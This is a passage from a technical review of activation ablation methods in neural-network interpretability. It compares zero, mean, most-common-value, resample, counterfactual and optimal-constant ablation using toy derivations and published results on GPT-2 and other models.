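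Zero can also be the less damaging choice. In convolutional image networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that zeroing more and more units did significantly less harm than setting them to their means. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, used zero for small image classifiers and found the mean slightly less damaging in a few cases. Many units in such networks are rectified, meaning they output zero whenever their input is negative. The first result likely occurs because zero is a common value for these units, while holding many of them at their means produces a combination of weak activations that no real image causes.

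### Testing the defence of zero in reasoning models

Park and colleagues give two main reasons for using zero ablation. It shows what happens when a head is removed completely, and mean ablation had barely separated reasoning heads from base-model heads in their pilot. They call it a "head-removal sensitivity test" and do not claim that it is the only correct method.

Their main experiments let us check whether zero separates the groups better. In two DeepSeek models, they zeroed about 5 to 10 heads at a time from one of three groups: those found only in the reasoning model's circuits, those found only in the base model's circuits, and those from circuits for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

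| Heads set to zero | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Base-model heads | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| TriviaQA heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

In the pilot, which tested the smaller model on AMC, mean ablation did not separate the two groups of heads. Zero ablation does separate them on the same model and benchmark, but in the opposite order from the one expected. Zeroing the base-model heads lowers the score by 13 points, while zeroing the reasoning heads lowers it by 7. On AIME 2024 the order is as expected, but the difference is a single problem out of 30. In the larger model, zeroing either group raises the AIME score by 13 points, so zero ablation does not separate them there.

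The differences are also small compared with the noise. The unablated model scored about 60 on AMC in the pilot and 66.2 in the main experiment, a gap as large as the one between the two groups of heads, so neither experiment gives a firm ranking. Even a clear separation between the groups would not show that zero ablation was the better measure. Mean ablation should give similar scores to two groups that carry equally useful information, but zero ablation could still separate them if one group had larger offsets.

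Comparing zeroing with partial removal gives another reason for caution. In Qwen3-8B, with its explicit reasoning mode turned off, Park and colleagues either zeroed a set of heads or halved their outputs. Zeroing raised the AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 36.6, while halving lowered it to 20.0. On AMC, zeroing lowered the score by 6 points and halving lowered it by 11. If the change in score measured how much the heads contribute, halving should have had a smaller effect than zeroing, in the same direction. Noise may explain part of this, but the results give little support to reading a zero-ablation score as the size of a contribution.

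The first part of the defence is correct, because only zero ablation shows what happens when someone removes these heads and changes nothing else. But the main text goes further and treats a drop in the target score as "strong causal evidence" that the heads are a critical part of the reasoning circuit. That does not follow, because zeroing the TriviaQA heads, which the researchers had selected for general knowledge, reduced the smaller model's score to zero on all four benchmarks, a far larger drop than zeroing the reasoning heads caused. The TriviaQA heads may carry information that the model uses for every task, or they may supply a constant without which it stops working. The pilot cannot distinguish these explanations because it compared only reasoning heads and base-model heads. Mean ablation of the TriviaQA heads could distinguish them, since a large recovery in the scores would mean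 that zeroing had hurt the model mainly by removing the constant.

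## Replacing the activation with a mean, a typical value or a value from another input

Mean ablation keeps a unit's offset and removes its variation, and the inputs the experimenter averages over determine which is which.

### Building a mean for one task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom sent a letter to". The correct completion is Anna, the name that appears only once, and the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. The researchers traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they tested by switching off the other heads. Zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output as a bias.

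In one experiment with mean ablation, researchers first wrote reference sentences with the same grammar as the test sentences but three different names, such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Mark sent a letter to". They ran the model on these sentences and averaged each head's outputs separately for each sentence template and token position. Then they ran the model on a test sentence and replaced the output of each head at each position outside the circuit with the matching average.

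When a name-copying head's output is replaced with its mean over the reference sentences, it no longer identifies a particular name, because the names vary, but it still indicates that some name comes next. Every test sentence repeats a name, and the model uses that repetition to find the answer. A mean over the test sentences would preserve this information, so the reference sentences use a third name instead of repeating one. Averaging within each template keeps the grammatical information, which the researchers did not want to remove, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

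### One mean, or one for each position

Other researchers average across token positions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which searched for heads that take over when others fail, used a single mean for each head, taken over all positions in 96 prompts from the same task. Replacing an activation with this mean removes more than using a separate mean for each position, because it also removes any difference between positions.

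Let a unit average 5 at the first position and 15 at the second, with a variance of 1 at each. Its pooled mean is 10. Writing in 10 moves the unit by about 5 at either position, so with a readout weight of 1 the mean squared change is 25 + 1 = 26. Writing in 5 at the first position and 15 at the second gives a change of only 1. In general, the variance splits into a part between positions and a part within them, and the two scores in the linear setting are

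**w²(σ²_between + σ²_within)** for the pooled mean and **w²σ²_within** for separate means.

A mean pooled across positions is suitable for testing whether the model uses the unit to track position. Separate means for each position suit tasks with fixed templates, where position corresponds to grammatical role. In ordinary text, the twentieth token can be anything, so separate means preserve little beyond the distance from the start.

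### How many inputs to average

A mean over a few inputs still carries traces of those inputs. If the experimenter averages n independent draws, the average has a variance of σ²/n around the true mean, and the expected squared change in the output becomes

w²σ²(1 + 1/n).

With n = 1 this is 2w²σ², the score for resampling, and as n grows it falls toward w²σ², the score for an exact mean. The score is 25% above this minimum with four inputs and 1% above it with a hundred.

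*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found this effect in the circuit for names. Wang and colleagues had reported that the circuit preserved 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. The later researchers got the same figure with a mean over only about four prompts, and the percentage rose as they added more. They suspect that a mean over a few prompts pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while a mean over many only removes the information. Each head's error is small, but the errors could add up because all the ablated heads take their means from the same few prompts and so favour the same names.

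### Features that are constant across the reference inputs

Mean ablation gives a score of zero to any feature that is constant over the reference distribution, however much the model depends on it. Suppose a researcher studies how a model predicts the output of Python code and uses only Python prompts. A latent that represents "this is Python" might have a value of 40 on all of them. Its mean is then also 40, so mean ablation changes nothing and the latent is left out of the circuit, even though the model might fail completely without it.

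The Python latent's zero score is convenient for explaining how the model handles one program differently from another. Zero ablation would add to the circuit the Python latent and every other latent the model needs to read code at all, and the circuit could become too large to understand. But the zero score would mislead someone asking which latents the behaviour depends on. Adding prose to the reference inputs would bring the latent back into the circuit, because its value would then vary.

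In the online discussion of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, a reader pointed out that a mean over general web text should work just as well as zero ablation for finding everything a model needs to perform a task from scratch, including whatever identifies the task. One of the researchers, who had recommended zero ablation for this purpose, agreed. For an always-active unit, the web-text mean seems the better choice because it removes what is specific to the task but keeps constants that the model needs on any text, such as massive activations.

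The same paper includes a case where the right answer is known, because a compiler wrote the model's weights to carry out a given program. At each position, this tiny transformer outputs the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One attention head takes only positional information from the input. This information is the same for every input, so resampling does not change it, and the connection that carries it appears unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection appears essential.

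Earlier researchers had used zero ablation to define the correct circuit but resampling to search for it, and their three search algorithms seemed to miss parts of the circuit. The later paper used resampling for both and made all three algorithms ablate connections instead of whole components. With these changes, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

### When the mean is a value the unit never takes

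Consider a unit that takes only the values 8 and 12, equally often. A detector in a later layer fires when the unit lies between 9 and 11, most strongly at 10:

d(a) = max(0, 1 − |a − 10|).

Let the output be y = 5d(a). In normal operation the detector never fires, so the output is always 0 and the unit has no effect on it. The unit's mean is 10, so mean ablation triggers the detector on every input and changes the output from 0 to 5.

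| Value written in | Detector | Squared change in y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean: 10 | 1 | 25 |
| Resampled: 8 or 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Most common value: 8 or 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |

Mean ablation gives the unit a large score, although the unit's activations on real inputs never affect the output. In the linear setting, the mean was the least damaging constant, but here it does more damage than setting the activation to zero.

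The example is artificial, but real models contain units like it. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* plotted the activations of neurons in RoBERTa, a language model, and found one whose activations had two peaks, neither at zero. For most of the neurons, activations clustered around zero, and the mean was close to the most common value.

*Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for testing explanations of model behaviour, gives a more general version of the problem. Training does not constrain how a model responds to activations that never occur, so its response to the mean may be arbitrary. For example, a model that predicts a number might happen to predict higher numbers when one unimportant module is at its mean. Mean ablation would then increase the errors on data where the model usually guesses too high, making the module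 look useful, and reduce them on data where it usually guesses too low, making the module look harmful.

### The most common value

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposed peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value instead of an average. The experimenter sorts the neuron's activations into narrow bins, finds the fullest bin and uses the value at its centre. This value is zero if a latent is usually zero, but for an always-active unit it is a value that later layers often receive. The method therefore extends the idea that "off" is a unit's usual state to units that are never near zero.

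The experiment ablated randomly chosen neurons inside attention heads, 10% more at each step, and measured how often the model's top prediction was correct.

| Replacement | Mistral 7B, half ablated | RoBERTa, half ablated | RoBERTa, 90% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 51.3% | 52.6% | 6.4% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 51.1% | 10.5% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 48.7% | 11.2% |
| Resampled from random tokens | 26.1% | 24.8% | 7.6% |

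Without ablation, the accuracies were 60.1% for Mistral and 73.0% for RoBERTa. The most common value usually reduced accuracy the least, but it was only slightly better than the mean, and it was worse than both the mean and zero when 90% of RoBERTa's neurons were ablated. In an image model, the choice among the three constants made no statistically significant difference.

Even a small advantage for the most common value over the mean is informative, because the linear formula predicts that the mean will do less damage. Suppose a unit is at 10 on a tenth of inputs and at zero otherwise, so its mean is 1 and its variance is 9. Replacing its activation with the mean gives an average squared change of 9, while replacing it with zero, the most common value, gives 10. The most common value can do less damage only if the rest of the network, or the measure of accuracy, is nonlinear.

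*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero in image networks does less damage than setting them to their mean. This fits the same pattern, since zero is probably the most common value for many of the rectified units in those networks. The mean did more damage even though the researchers calculated a separate mean for every position in the image.

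Both comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, because they used networks that are small or old by current standards and measured how much damage each constant did without searching for the constant that does least. The most common value can also change with the width of the bins, and it means little for a unit whose activations spread evenly over a range. For the unit that takes the values 8 and 12, both values are equally common, and using either one leaves the activation unchanged on half the inputs and off by 4 on the rest.

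### Resampling from a random input

Resample ablation takes the replacement from another input, the donor. It averages the effects of many replacements, where mean ablation applies one averaged activation. If f(x, r) is the network's output on input x with the value r written into the unit, the two methods calculate

f(x, E[r]) for the mean and E[f(x, r)] for resampling,

where E denotes an average over donors. The two agree when f is linear in r. In the detector example the mean gives 5 and resampling gives 0.

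Resampling uses only values the unit really takes, so it cannot trigger a detector by landing between them. But the value comes from another input, the donor, and often misrepresents the current one. For the unit that is at 11 for plural subjects and 9 for singular ones, resampling from a singular donor puts a 9 into a plural sentence, and later layers receive a clear but false signal that the subject is singular. The damage then comes from both removing true information and adding false information, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing.

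Chan and colleagues prefer resampling partly because replacing an activation with a constant removes variation that the model may use. They imagine a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, that normally relies on the first two. During training, dropout sometimes set M2 to zero, and the model learned to use M3 when that happened. Setting M2 to zero in an experiment therefore activates M3, and performance barely falls, which makes M2 look irrelevant. Resampling gives M2 a value from another input, so M2 still appears to be working and the model doesn't switch to M3. Performance drops because the model is using false information.

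Zero ablation correctly shows that this model can work without M2, and resampling correctly shows that the model uses M2 when it is present. Resampling is the more relevant test for Chan and colleagues, who were testing claims that a component does not matter to an explanation of how a model normally works.

The effect of a single donor can be misleading. For the unit at 9 or 11, a single draw has a standard deviation of 1, so the average over 100 draws has a standard error of 0.1. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compared each head's importance before and after other heads were removed. It drew one replacement for the head and used it both times, so that a difference between draws would not be mistaken for a difference between conditions.

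Donor inputs also need to resemble the inputs under study. The 2024 experiment on peak ablation took its donor activations from random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model. Resampling performed poorly there partly because these activations are unusual for normal text, so the results do not show how well resampling from similar sentences would work.

False information becomes a bigger problem when the experimenter overwrites everything outside a circuit. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a circuit alone preserved the full model's prediction in 33% of cases when the other components were set to zero, but in only 3% when they were given resampled values. The 33% figure may be inflated, because zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes components that normally lower the predicted token's score. That score can then end up higher than in the intact model.

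Constants have a different weakness when an algorithm searches for a small circuit. According to a comment on *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, if many units are zero- or mean-ablated, the search can choose to ablate important units whose effects cancel. The circuit then gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The comment recommends ablating at random instead of always ablating completely. Random replacements should make cancellation harder to exploit, because the errors would have to cancel on every draw.

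### Choosing the paired input

In counterfactual ablation, the experimenter replaces the feature's activation with its value on another input x′, chosen to match the original input x except for the information under study. In the linear setting, this changes the output by w(a(x′) − a(x)), so anything the two inputs share has no effect on the score.

The choice of input pair therefore determines what the ablation measures. The unit that tracks plurality might be at 10.8 on the past-tense version of a plural sentence. Replacing 11 with 9 tests what the unit contributes to plurality, and replacing 11 with 10.8 tests what it contributes to tense. If the two inputs differ in both, the ablation mixes the two contributions.

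*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used this method to study prompts in which every sum is one too large, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and the model has to continue the pattern. A prompt with ordinary addition is a natural comparison because the model still has to read the numbers and add them, but doesn't have to add the extra one. Replacing the outputs of a group of attention heads with their outputs on the ordinary prompt lowered accuracy on the altered sums to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time.

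Zero ablation and mean ablation gave the same percentages. The mean came from 100 ordinary-addition examples, so it too preserved what the heads do in normal addition. The agreement supports the finding that these heads add the extra 1. But scores of 0% and 100% can hide differences between the methods, so the agreement is weak evidence that the choice of baseline would not matter for heads with smaller effects.

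In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) built pairs of inputs by taking true statements about the world and replacing one fact in each with another of the same kind, such as one city with another, while keeping the rest of the wording the same. They then kept only the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs for each of four models. In Llama-3-8B, giving a single neuron the value it had on the paired statement reduced the model's combined preference for the correct verdicts by 53%.

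### Comparing replacements on one scale

Ahmad and colleagues also worked out how zero, mean and resample ablation relate to such a swap. For an input x and its pair x′, let m be the midpoint between the unit's two activations and let Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Writing in a value v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The original value has a dose of +1, the paired value has −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither, has 0. The doses below are for the unit whose value is 11 on plural subjects and 9 on singular ones.

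| Value written in | Dose on a plural sentence | Dose on its singular pair |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +1 | −1 |
| 10, the mean | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −10 | +10 |

The mean is neutral here, and resampling from a balanced set is equally likely to change nothing or to swap singular and plural. Zero is far below the normal range, so if a later layer treats low values as singular, zero makes both sentences look extremely singular. Zero ablation of an always-active unit can therefore exaggerate the information it is meant to remove.

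The mean is neutral only for pairs whose midpoint equals the mean. If another pair of sentences puts the unit at 10.6 and 10.4, the midpoint is 10.5 and the values are 0.2 apart. Replacing both values with the mean of 10 gives a dose of −5 on the first sentence and +5 on the second. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, the mean also gave large doses to pairs with a small difference, although the average dose was close to neutral.

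The dose also affects how later units respond. Ahmad and colleagues varied it in the one or two neurons that accounted for most of each model's verdict and measured how the contributions of later units changed. They tested 81 units that these neurons could influence. Of these, 68 responded reliably, and the response was close to linear for doses between −1 and +1. Fifty-two of them normally opposed the verdict and did so less as the signal weakened, which would look like compensation in an ordinary ablation. If this holds more widely, two ablations of the same unit can produce different amounts of apparent self-repair because they deliver different doses. The evidence comes from one true-or-false task, and the response stops being linear below −1, so the linear relationship can't be used to correct a zero ablation with a dose of −10.

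### Is the mean only a cheap substitute for resampling?

Another question in the discussion of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* was whether there is any reason to use mean ablation other than to approximate resampling with less compute. One of the researchers replied that both take the same amount of compute, since each overwrites one activation with another, and that resampling biases the model towards a particular wrong output.

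One example is a circuit that identifies which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation gave 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resampling gave 0%, because the inserted activations pushed the model towards a particular wrong sport.

A form of resampling that takes more computation runs the model with many donors and averages the results. This average, E[f(x, r)], is a reasonable target for an experimenter who wants to know what the model would do without the unit's information. Using the mean activation or a single donor approximates it with less computation. The mean gives the average exactly if the later computation is linear, but can be far off if it is not, as with the detector. A single donor is correct on average, but any one run may be far off.

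In the sports test, the donors all came from a sport other than the athlete's. If donors had been chosen at random and the three sports were equally common, a third of the donors would have shared the athlete's sport. A model that always answered with the donor's sport would then have scored 33%, the same as under mean ablation. Part of the gap between 33% and 0% therefore comes from excluding matching donors, which makes the test closer to counterfactual ablation.

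But the reply is still partly right, because accuracy doesn't measure how confident the model is. Suppose that after mean ablation the model gives each sport a probability of 1/3. Its log loss, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability, is then ln 3, or about 1.10. Suppose that after resampling it instead gives 98% to the donor's sport and 1% to each of the others. With random donors the accuracy is still 33%, but the average loss is about 3.08, because the model is confidently wrong two times out of three.

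Averaging the predicted probabilities over many donors before calculating the loss brings each sport's probability back to 1/3 and the loss back to 1.10. An experimenter who wants to measure only the effect of missing information should therefore average the model's outputs before scoring them, because scoring each run separately also counts the harm from false information.

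## Replacing the activation with the least damaging constant

Averaging a model's predictions over many donors limits the harm from false information, but it takes many runs for each input. Optimal ablation replaces the activation with the same constant for every input, and the experimenter picks the constant that damages the model's output least. Li and Janson derive the method by asking how important a unit is, meaning how well the model could have done the task without it.

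### Why the smallest loss is the one to measure

Li and Janson use the KL divergence to compare the ablated model's predictions with the full model's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows when the ablated model gives a low probability to a token that the full model gave a high one. A unit's loss gap is the average divergence over one task's inputs.

Running a network without a unit means total ablation, which replaces the unit's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the input. This value can be zero, the mean, or the unit's activation on a randomly chosen input. Counterfactual ablation and added noise are only partial ablations, because the replacement still depends on the input.

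Every total ablation deletes all the information the unit carried about the input. It can also spoof, which means that the replacement value either makes the model treat the input as a different one or conflicts with the rest of the network, so that the model treats the input in a way it never treated any training input. Because all total ablations delete the same information, Li and Janson attribute any difference in damage between them to spoofing.

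They illustrate this with a model that has two possible inputs and two labels, and uses one unit to tell the inputs apart. Without the unit's information, a reasonable prediction would give each label a probability of 1/2, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Replacing the unit's value with its value for the other input makes the model give the wrong label a probability of 1, so the loss is infinite.

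### The constant and the proof

Let f(x, c) be the model's output on input x with the constant c written into the unit, and f(x) its normal output. The loss gap for that constant is

g(c) = E[L(f(X, c), f(X))],

where L is the loss and E averages over the task's inputs. The optimal constant a* is the value of c that makes g(c) smallest.

No total ablation can have a smaller gap than a*. If a random replacement R is independent of the input, the runs in which R equals r cover the same mix of inputs as before, so their average loss is g(r), as if the experimenter had always written in r. The overall gap is therefore the average of g(R), which cannot be lower than the minimum of g, g(a*). In the two-unit example, resampling the always-active unit mixes the constants 9 and 11, which each give a gap of 2, while the constant 10 gives a gap of 1.

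The proof assumes that the experimenter scores each run separately. Averaging the predictions over donors before scoring them can give a lower loss than any constant. This would happen in the athlete example if every constant made the model as confident as a single donor does. Li and Janson acknowledge the underlying problem: if a unit normally carries strong and exact information, there may be no value that hedges between inputs, and some spoofing remains.

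### Finding the constant

Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent. They start from the unit's mean on the task, run the model on a small batch of inputs, and adjust the constant to lower the loss gap, keeping the model's weights fixed. A search that stops short of the true minimum still gives a valid total ablation, but overstates the optimal gap.

An approximate formula shows how the result relates to the mean. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, studies how to shrink a network by replacing units with constants. For each input i, let aᵢ be the unit's activation, gᵢ the slope of the loss at that activation and hᵢ its curvature. Writing in c then changes the loss by roughly

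gᵢ(c − aᵢ) + ½hᵢ(c − aᵢ)².

Adding this up over the inputs and minimising gives

**c = (Σ hᵢaᵢ − Σ gᵢ) / Σ hᵢ**,

provided the curvatures add up to a positive number.

With Li and Janson's loss, the slopes are zero because the divergence from the model's own output reaches its minimum of zero at aᵢ. The formula then gives a mean weighted by curvature, so inputs where the output is more sensitive to the unit count for more. For a linear readout and squared error, the curvature is the same on every input and the formula gives the ordinary mean, so optimal and mean ablation agree in the two-unit example.

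The two methods give different constants when sensitivity varies. Suppose the unit takes the values 9 and 11 equally often, with a curvature of 1 at 9 and 3 at 11. The best constant is (9 + 33)/4 = 10.5, where the average damage is 0.75, compared with 1 at the mean. The approximation is local, so it should work best for a unit with a narrow spread, however large its offset. If later layers respond abruptly between the unit's usual values, as the detector in the previous section did, a direct search is necessary.

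### The test on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small with Wang and colleagues' name task, in which the correct completion is the name that appears only once. They ablated the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks one at a time. They used separate means and optimal constants for each token position. For counterfactual ablation, they used the same sentence with different names.

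| Baseline | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median unit) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median unit, the optimal gap is a third of the mean-ablation gap and a ninth of the zero-ablation gap. If Li and Janson are right about spoofing, about two thirds of the mean-ablation gap for a typical unit does not come from lost information. These ratios compare each method with the optimal constant, so the blog post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* misreads them when it cites this result as showing that the three common methods disagree by a factor of 3 to 10. The average gaps for zero and mean ablation differ by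 a factor of only 1.4.

The optimal constant's advantage is even larger in the averages than in the medians, since 0.0035 is under 9% of 0.0405. The units that do the most damage under mean ablation must therefore be the ones where a better constant helps most. Zero ablation also had an advantage it often lacks, because Li and Janson did not ablate any unit at the padding token that starts each sentence. They left it alone because its activations are the same for all inputs and attention heads fall back on it when no other token stands out. Massive activations tend to occur at such tokens, so zeroing this one too might have made the gaps for zero ablation much larger.

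The rank correlations are harder to interpret. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the older measures because the paired sentence shares most of its words with the original, so the replaced activation conflicts less with the rest of the network. Agreement with counterfactual ablation is some evidence for the optimal constant, but it cannot show that the constant is better. Li and Janson argue for that separately, and briefly, in their conference slides. They say that counterfactual ablation removes less information than the optimal constant but causes a higher loss, so most of the loss must come from spoofing. This inference holds only if the optimal constant doesn't itself help the model.

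### Circuits and factual recall

A sufficiency test overwrites nearly everything, so the choice of constant can matter more. Li and Janson described GPT-2 small as a graph of 32,491 connections and searched for small sets that could do the name task, learning the constants and the choice of connections together. When they kept 1,000 connections, the loss gap was 32% lower than the best they found with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling.

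Li and Janson also compared automatically found circuits with the one Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower than the hand-made one. With the other baselines, automated searches found even smaller circuits with gaps 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson trust the hand-made circuit, so they take this as a sign that the other baselines inflate its gap through spoofing. The evidence is suggestive, but a method that reduces the harm from leaving parts out would narrow the differences between circuits whether or not the hand-made one was right.

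Researchers have also used a fitted constant to study where GPT-2 XL stores facts. In causal tracing, they hide the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", restore the normal output of one part of the model, and measure how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. The usual way to hide the subject is to add noise to its token vectors. Noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, while replacing the vectors with a fitted constant lowered it to 8.7%. The constant lowered it further because noise leaves some of the subject readable.

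Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% under noise. Li and Janson had fitted the constant to maximise this recovery, so a higher peak is unsurprising. The drop in recovery elsewhere is better evidence. For groups of five layers centred on layers 15 to 23, recovery averaged 1.7%, down from 7.0% under noise.

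### When the constant helps too much

A search for the least damaging value will select whichever value gives the lowest loss, even if that value triggers computations the model does not normally perform. In the model that Chan and colleagues imagined, module M3 takes over whenever M2 is zero. The search would therefore set M2 to zero, and M2's loss gap would be near zero even though the intact model relies on M2.

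Li and Janson concede that the method may elicit mechanisms a model didn't previously use for the task, but argue that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task because the redundancy would waste capacity. However, in McGrath and colleagues' experiment, later layers that were not dormant made up for ablated attention layers. This shows that there is a good deal of spare capacity that a constant could trigger.

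Optimizing the constants in a circuit search is also a form of training. With 64 numbers for each head and 768 for each MLP block, GPT-2 small has about 18,000 adjustable values. Because these values are the same for every sentence, they can't indicate which name to choose, but together they can push the model towards the kind of answer the task calls for. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports a related danger in models whose weights are mostly zero, where pruning achieved a low loss even on a nonsense task. Its author advises against judging methods only by how small a circuit they find for a given loss, the comparison that most favours optimal constants.

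In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into simple pieces and train the split so that only a few pieces are needed on any input. Pieces count as unneeded only if the output survives when an adversary removes them, wholly or in part, in the most harmful combination. The network must therefore cope with every allowed removal, whereas optimal ablation only requires it to cope with some replacement. A piece that supplies a necessary constant should fail the adversarial test on every input, even though an activation that supplies the same constant would pass Li and Janson's test.

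### What happens to the offset

For an always-active unit, the search can keep the offset, and will if later layers need it. LLaMA-2 7B, for example, works almost perfectly when its massive activations are set to their means, but collapses when they are set to zero. The search for optimal constants starts from those means and can only improve on them, so the method would rank these activations among the least important values in the model. That ranking correctly reflects how little information they carry, but wrongly suggests that the model can do without them.

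Massive activations also fit poorly into the division between deletion and spoofing. Zeroing one removes a constant offset that later layers depend on, but gives them no false information about the text. Deletion covers only information about the input, so the missing offset has to count as spoofing, which includes states that did not occur in training. Missing offsets may therefore account for part of the ninefold difference between zero and optimal ablation on the name task, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

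Running both zero and optimal ablation helps reveal the offset's effect. In the linear setting, the zero-ablation score exceeds the optimal-ablation score by exactly the offset's contribution, w²μ². In a deep network, the difference also includes side effects, such as those of normalisation.

The optimal gap is often the more useful number for an engineer who plans to delete the unit and move the constant into the next layer's biases. If the engineer also retrains the smaller network, the choice may hardly matter. When Asiaee pruned the last block of a small image model and then retrained it, every method, including removing units at random, finished within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62% accuracy.

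Li and Janson also consider training a model so that a zero activation conveys no information. Dropout, which sets random units to zero during training, has roughly this effect. But it produces a different model from the one under study, and it encourages the model to spread each computation over many redundant units, which makes each unit harder to interpret.

### One constant for each task and loss

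The optimal constant depends on the task. A constant fitted to sentences about Anna and Tom may do badly on ordinary web text, so a unit's scores on two tasks can come from two different ablated models. But anyone deleting the unit has to choose one constant for all tasks.

The least damaging constant also depends on how loss is measured. Li and Janson describe a model that computes a nearly ideal answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. The unit that adds the noise matters only if loss is measured against the model's own output rather than the correct label. They prefer the model's own output, partly because a circuit fitted to correct labels can outperform the full model by leaving out parts that help with other tasks. A unit's importance could then be negative, which cannot happen with their loss.

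### Later use and the unfamiliar-value objection

Researchers have discussed optimal ablation more than they have used it. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists it alongside zero and mean ablation. Li and Subramani call zero an arbitrary value and describe optimal ablation as an alternative, but did not use it in their experiments.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct independent test in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Circuits found with optimal constants scored about the same as circuits found with mean ablation, and both scored below those found with counterfactual ablation. They expected counterfactual ablation to score highest because the benchmark evaluates circuits with counterfactual inputs. They also learned the constants separately from the circuit, whereas Li and Janson learned both together. The test therefore doesn't settle which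 baseline is best, but it shows that the large advantage of optimal constants on the name task need not carry over. Mueller and colleagues also warn that the method becomes computationally intractable as models grow.

They also argue for using only values that a component actually takes, which gradient descent does not guarantee. In the detector example, any constant that leaves the detector inactive does no damage, even 5,000, which is far from any value the unit takes. Optimal ablation correctly gives the unit a score of zero, but the constant it finds does not indicate the unit's normal "off" state.

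Li and Janson respond that replacing a neuron's value with a common one can still put the model in an unfamiliar state. The other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any replacement produces a combination that never occurs in the unmodified model. In their view, an unfamiliar combination is harmless if later layers process it as they would the original, while a common value can still give those layers wrong information about the input.

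## Matching the replacement to the rest of the network's state

A replacement value can be normal for a unit and still be inconsistent with the rest of the network's state. Suppose two units, u and v, always have the same value, which is 9 for half of inputs and 11 for the other half. Resampling u from a random input sets it to 9 or 11, both common values for u. But half the time u and v will then have different values, a combination that no input produces.

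Resampling matches the unit's own distribution, since u still takes the values 9 and 11 equally often over many inputs. But a distribution-matched replacement must also fit the values of the other units on the current input. One way to do this is to draw u only from inputs on which the other units have those same values. This samples u from its conditional distribution given the other units, whereas ordinary resampling draws u independently of them.

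The clash can be severe even if the units are not exact copies. If two units have a correlation of 0.99, and each is measured in standard deviations from its own mean, the difference between them on real inputs has a standard deviation of only 0.14. When one unit is at +1 and the other is at −1, the difference is 2, or about 14 standard deviations, even though each value is common on its own.

### Mixing two natural activations

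Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that almost any dependence between units causes this problem. In their simplest example, the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one point and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

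√(r² + r²) = √2 · r,

or about 1.41 times the radius. Most mixtures do not go this far. If both points come from anywhere in the disc with equal chances, only about 9% of mixtures land outside it. But if the natural activations form a thin ring instead of a filled disc, nearly every mixture misses the ring.

The proof covers any number of units. Mixing is always safe only if every combination of the units' individual values is itself a natural activation. If the set of natural activations is convex (without holes or dents), it must then be a box with sides parallel to the axes. The proof is about which combinations are possible and doesn't address how often an experiment produces impossible ones.

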